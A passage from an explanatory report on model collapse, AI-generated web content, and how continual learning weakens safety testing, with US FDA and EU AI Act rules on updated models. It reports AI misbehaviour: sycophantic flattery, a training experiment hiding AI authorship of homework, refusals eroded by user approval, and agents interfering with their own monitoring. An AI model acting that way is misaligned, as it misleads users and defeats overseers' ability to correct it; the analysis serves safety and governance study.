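With accumulation, the squared error in the regression rose to 1.63 times the first model's. If all 100 batches had been real data, it would have fallen to about a hundredth of the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulation avoids collapse, meaning that the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and the accumulating models did collapse by that definition.

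The same difference, between no longer improving and getting worse, explains much of the apparent conflict with more pessimistic proofs. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), theorists have shown that a model can stop improving as its training set grows if as little as 0.1% of the data is generated.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that completely replacing earlier training data with model output is unrealistic, because existing web text remains available after a model is trained and the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text. They expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how soon, but they don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error.

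A developer may collect all the data but have only enough computation to train on part of it. Kazdan and colleagues studied this middle case in *Collapse or Thrive* (2025) and found gradual degradation. Schaeffer worked on all three of these more reassuring papers, so they aren't independent. Even so, accumulation describes current practice much better than replacement does, and the case against sudden collapse is strong.

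Losing rare material would harm some language varieties more than others. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that dialects and languages with little written text are already rare in the data. Filters meant to remove generated text may also discard authentic writing in these varieties because it looks unusual.

Text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is almost all written by people, but it contains nothing about later events. A developer who wants a recent knowledge cutoff has to use recent pages, many of which are now partly or wholly generated by models.

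### How much of the web is generated

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use heavily for training. They ran detection software on the pages and corrected for its errors, partly by measuring how often it flagged pages from before 2022. In August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to test contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

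Generated text is unevenly spread:

| Pages, August 2026 | Share with generated or edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

Sites with few important inbound links account for about four-fifths of the growth. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect less generated text than the overall figure suggests, but would also collect less of the unusual human writing that appears on small sites.

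In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center reported a much lower figure. In their July 2026 sample, 10% of English-language pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, although Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English. Pew didn't correct for detection errors, and the teams may also have differed in which pages they included and how much AI editing they counted. These differences don't clearly explain the threefold gap, so the exact share remains uncertain. Both studies found that the share is rising and is much lower on government and university sites.

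The share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship on over a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 35% of new English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. These sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, the kind of narrowing one would expect from the bell curve. But the researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI-generated text and the rate of factual errors. Their data also can't show that repeated training caused the similarity, since a single model writing many pages would produce it too.

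### A slow loop with no clicks

If developers collected new web text twice a year, 100 generations of models would take 50 years, while Monolith sends out 100 updates in under two hours. Language-model developers therefore have time to notice a problem between releases and change the training data.

However, language-model developers have less control over the source of their data than an advertising company, which owns its log and knows which ads its model chose to show. They collect pages from millions of publishers, who may have used any company's model, and have to guess which pages are generated. Their guesses can be poor. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the generated text in a non-English benchmark, so the researchers used it only on English pages.

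The two loops also differ in whether mistakes get corrected. When a recommender overestimates the appeal of an item it shows, click data corrects the estimate, although the recommender can still narrow what people see by neglecting other items. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the text as written, including any errors. If an earlier model invented a date and someone published it, the next model is penalised for predicting the correct date when it trains on that text.

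### Generated data that someone has checked

Developers also train on generated text deliberately, often with good results. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all of the stories in TinyStories, and models with fewer than 10 million weights learned from them to write simple, coherent English. A developer who does this knows where the text came from, chooses what to generate and can throw away bad examples.

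Checking a model's answers before training on them can supply the correction that web text lacks. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 mathematics problems and gets 300 right. If the next model trained on all the answers, 70% of its training data would be wrong. If a checking program accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, 270 right answers and 70 wrong ones remain, so only about 21% of the data are wrong. The next model can then outperform the first, because the checker has added information that the first model didn't reliably use.

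*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked subset of generated data worked substantially better than training on unchecked data, and sometimes better than on the full human-written dataset. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a theoretical study of linear regression, found that the benefit of checking depends on the checker's bias and selectivity and on how much data the model generates. A checker that always rejects an unusual but correct method will remove that method from every new training set.

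Repeated rounds of training on generated data can still make a model worse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a reward model to filter generated solutions to mathematics problems. Performance first improved and then declined when every round used the same amount of data, but usually kept improving when the amount increased each round. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated which individual mathematical skills a model had mastered. Training on accumulated generated data could strengthen skills that were already strong and weaken those with little support, a change that an average score can hide.

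## What safety tests and approvals are worth when the weights keep changing

Retraining can weaken a model's rarer skills and its safe behaviour even while its average score rises. Developers test large language models before release, for example to see whether they will help someone write malware. Regulators require checks on some medical and hiring systems before companies can sell them. Both kinds of check work best on a product that doesn't change afterwards.

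### Why test results expire

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. If the requests are a fair sample, the testers can be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than 0.1% of such requests (after n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n). That limit applies to the weights they tested. After an update, the 3,000 refusals are good evidence about the new model only if something limits how much the update can change its behaviour.

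For the hand-worked click model, it is easy to prove a limit on how much an update can change a prediction. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so if an update moves each of the three weights behind a prediction by at most 0.1, their sum moves by at most 0.3 and the predicted probability by at most 7.5 percentage points. In a deep network, a change in one layer passes through all the layers above it, so a limit calculated this way is usually too loose to be useful.

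### What could limit the change

Keeping updates small gives some protection, but small changes add up. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each update raises that by 0.01 percentage points. A test with 3,000 requests can't detect one such step, because chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.18 points. A model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would go through about 1,750 updates in a year, and the rate would rise by 17.5 points. Testers who compared each version only with the one before it might never notice the rise. If they compared it with the version they had approved, they would see a clear difference after about three weeks, when the rate had doubled.

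The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, with new tests if it drifts further. The difficulty is in choosing the distance. Distance between weights is a poor guide, since shrinking all of a network's weights can leave its predicted classes unchanged. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs is better, but an average over ordinary requests can hide a dangerous change. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model goes from complying with 1% of these to complying with half. On the dangerous requests, the divergence is

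0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61,

but averaged over all requests it is only 0.00016. Operators therefore have to measure drift separately on dangerous requests, which they can do only for dangers they have thought of.

Developers could also repeat the safety tests after every update. Current tests are too expensive for that, as Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), a set of slides on how changing models affect safety work. They could instead run a few cheap tests on every update and the full set once a month, much as Meta checks full copies of its recommendation models more thoroughly than partial updates. The cheap tests would then have to catch anything that could do serious harm before the next full set.

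Repeated testing can also let bad versions through by luck. Suppose the tests catch a bad version 80% of the time, and a developer whose update fails keeps adjusting it and trying again. If every attempt is equally bad and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Chan also warns that a model may adapt to the tests if their results are used in its training. Developers can keep some tests out of both training and the choice between versions. But repeating tests won't reveal a fault that none of them cover, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

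Developers can also limit which weights change. This works well for parts of a recommender, where updating the rain jacket's embedding row can't alter a prediction that doesn't use that row. In a language model, developers can train only a small LoRA correction. If something goes wrong, they can delete it and return to exactly the model they tested. But users get answers from the corrected model, and even a small correction can change how it responds to a harmful request. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that the weights behind a model's refusals are not separate from those behind its abilities. It suggests designing models with a stable part for safety behaviour and another part that learns, though this is still only a proposal.

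The same essay suggests monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features produced refusals, a program could check them after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. Current methods for finding such features assume fixed weights, and nobody has mature tools for tracking them through training.

Chan lists two methods that might still work on a changing model. The first is to screen the model's answers with a separate classifier whose weights stay fixed, although the updated model may produce answers unlike those the classifier was tested on. The second is to test whether the model behaves consistently, which testers can do without a new list of correct answers. For example, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night. Chan says that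 neither method is enough alone and that researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning.

### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Further training can undo a language model's safety training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small number of harmful examples could do this. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could unintentionally weaken safety training.

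In 2025 other researchers found that training on harmless data did more damage when the data were unlike what the model had seen before, or when training continued until the model overfitted. Another group found that after a model had been trained to forget certain information, fine-tuning it on related text could bring that information back. Bakman and colleagues then proved that testing a model's outputs, however thoroughly, can't guarantee how it will behave after an update. Their proof doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause harm.

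Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier behaviour better, so it may cause less accidental damage. But it doesn't protect against harmful behaviour that users reward, as Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a milder way that users' approval could weaken refusals. A coding assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that she is a security professional who needs the code for authorised testing. Most people who say this are telling the truth and are pleased when the assistant then helps. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it becomes more willing to help anyone who objects to a refusal, including the few who are lying. The earlier test of its refusals is then out of date, even though no one has attacked the model.

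### Losing the last word

Developers usually do safety training near the end, after a model has acquired most of its knowledge and skills. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 essay, calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that developers would lose it if models kept learning after deployment. For example, some developers remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, but a model that keeps learning could pick up the same material from its users, perhaps in pieces too small for a filter to recognise.

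The essay also argues that a model's values could change after release. Before release, developers choose the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed model would learn from whatever job it was doing. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. It cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

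Reflection is another possible cause. A model trained to be both helpful and honest will meet cases where it can't be fully both, and may decide that one matters more. An ordinary chatbot loses that conclusion when the conversation ends, but a model that stored it in its weights or notes would apply it in later conversations. If many copies shared a memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to the rest.

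This argument is more speculative than the one about training tasks. It depends on models questioning their broad goals as well as the steps towards them, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether they will. The risk also depends on how a model stores what it learns. If it uses text, people can read, filter and delete what is stored. Even so, an agent with months of notes is hard to test before release, because testers would have to invent a realistic history of what it had done and learned.

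The essay distinguishes bounded updates, which keep a model near its tested version, from unbounded ones, which can take it arbitrarily far away. It describes most of these risks as much more severe when updates are unbounded and people can't read what the model has learned. According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release such models to the public, and will probably keep them mostly internal and release tested snapshots unless competition pushes them to do otherwise. Cursor already releases tested snapshots of Composer, though the tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle.

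### Continued training as a remedy

Freezing the weights also preserves the model's faults. A model that gives dangerous advice in an untested situation may keep doing so until the next release, unless the developer can prevent it with instructions or a filter. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists faster correction as a possible benefit of continual learning, because developers could retrain a model soon after seeing it misbehave. They could also add some safety training before each update, so that their training would again be the last to shape the model. The essay cautions that a method that works well for teaching new skills may work less well for correcting values.

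Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, made the more general argument in his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. A model then doesn't have to behave well the first time it gets a new kind of input, because its developers can train on its mistakes and bring average performance back up before the mistakes add up to much. The remaining problem is to find a training objective that reflects what people want.

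Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 tasks an hour, and a change in what users ask for raises its error rate from 1% to 5%. If retraining takes five hours, the assistant makes 200 extra errors in that time. If each one wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the total loss is $200, and online training is a good remedy. But if one error in 1,000 destroys records worth $1 million, the expected loss is $200,000, and testing in advance is worth a great deal.

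Relying on later correction is reasonable only if errors do little harm and someone recognises them as errors. Composer's needless questions met both conditions, but GPT-4o's flattery failed the second because many users liked it, and more frequent training on their ratings would have made it worse. Correction must also remain possible, and it might not if an agent could interfere with its own monitoring or training.

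The worry about continual learning also depends on conditions. Updates must be able to make the model very different from the one testers saw, its work must reward some kind of bad behaviour, and the developer must fail to notice or correct the result. The worry applies more to an agent that learns from months of unsupervised work and can move money than to a film recommender that makes small updates and has a clear measure of user complaints, which is closer to Christiano's case.

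### Approving changes in advance: US medical devices

Regulators of medical software faced this problem before language models became common. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining required one, a hospital might keep using an outdated model. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

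The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make, then sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The device must keep its intended use, and the manufacturer must go back to the FDA if it wants to make a significant change outside the plan.

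Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early example. The software shows someone without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. Its maker, Caption Health, had included a change control plan for future modifications, more than two years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

A plan of this kind makes the manufacturer test new weights against limits fixed in advance, rather than rely on the old test results. For example, a hypothetical plan for an intensive-care alarm might allow retraining on recent hospital records if the new version still flags 90% of patients who die, with a specificity of at least 44%. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, one retraining cut specificity to 27%, so this plan would have blocked that version. But the test data need outcomes that the alarm hasn't changed. Otherwise the manufacturer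 would both train and judge the model on misleading records.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets those requirements. The system must be assessed again after any substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

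Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. This is similar to the FDA's approach, but the checking is often weaker. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself and no outside body reviews its plan.

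Article 15(4) requires providers to design systems that continue to learn so as to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains. This clearly covers a hiring system that retrains on the performance of people it recommended, because it gets no data on how rejected applicants would have done. An intensive-care alarm that gets worse because its correct warnings save lives fits the wording less well, since its outputs were not biased, but the Act's general accuracy requirement would still apply. The article sets no numerical limit on the strength of a loop.

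CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how hard it can be to distinguish a routine update from a substantial modification. (CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the paper's series support or input.) In one example, a retailer regularly retrains a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy for different demographic groups may change. Whether this requires a new assessment depends largely on what the provider foresaw in the first one. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, although a broad description gives an assessor less to check.

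In another example, a hospital uses four systems. One estimates the risks of surgery, and its provider makes it more accurate by retraining it on newer patients under an approved plan. Another uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The alarm system's weights haven't changed, but its inputs have, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Each system could comply on its own while the combination became less safe.

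CERRE recommends leaving routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Such a check would address the case where 1,750 updates each added 0.01 points. CERRE notes that the check would increase providers' compliance costs.

### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of the three provisions on modification and feedback loops. Article 15(4) of the Act will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

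The amendment to the Act did not postpone Article 43(4), so the article has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the requirements that a conformity assessment checks and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

The Act will cover systems already on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The regulation leaves open whether nightly retraining counts as a design change. If retraining alone doesn't count, an older hiring system could keep learning for years outside the high-risk rules, while an identical one launched later would need a plan for its changes.

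### General-purpose models

These rules compare an updated system with an earlier, approved version that had a defined purpose. A general-purpose language model usually has no such earlier version. Its developer may have tested it extensively, but not through a conformity assessment for a particular use. CERRE points out that the test for substantial modification is therefore hard to apply to general-purpose systems.

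A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. The rules are less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare applicants. They are also unclear when the model's developer later replaces the model inside an approved hiring tool. The company that built the tool may not have covered the new model in its plan, and may know little about how it differs from the old one.

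Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). These duties depend on someone being able to identify the model they cover. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the AI Act and a California law apply some rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If a model could gain dangerous abilities from its work after release, the amount of training computation would become a worse guide to which models need attention.

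Responsibility would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate again. The agent caused the change but couldn't have detected it, and the developer that could have detected it no longer controls the weights. Regulators might respond by monitoring each customer's copy, which would expose much of their private business, or by limiting how far developers let their models change in use.
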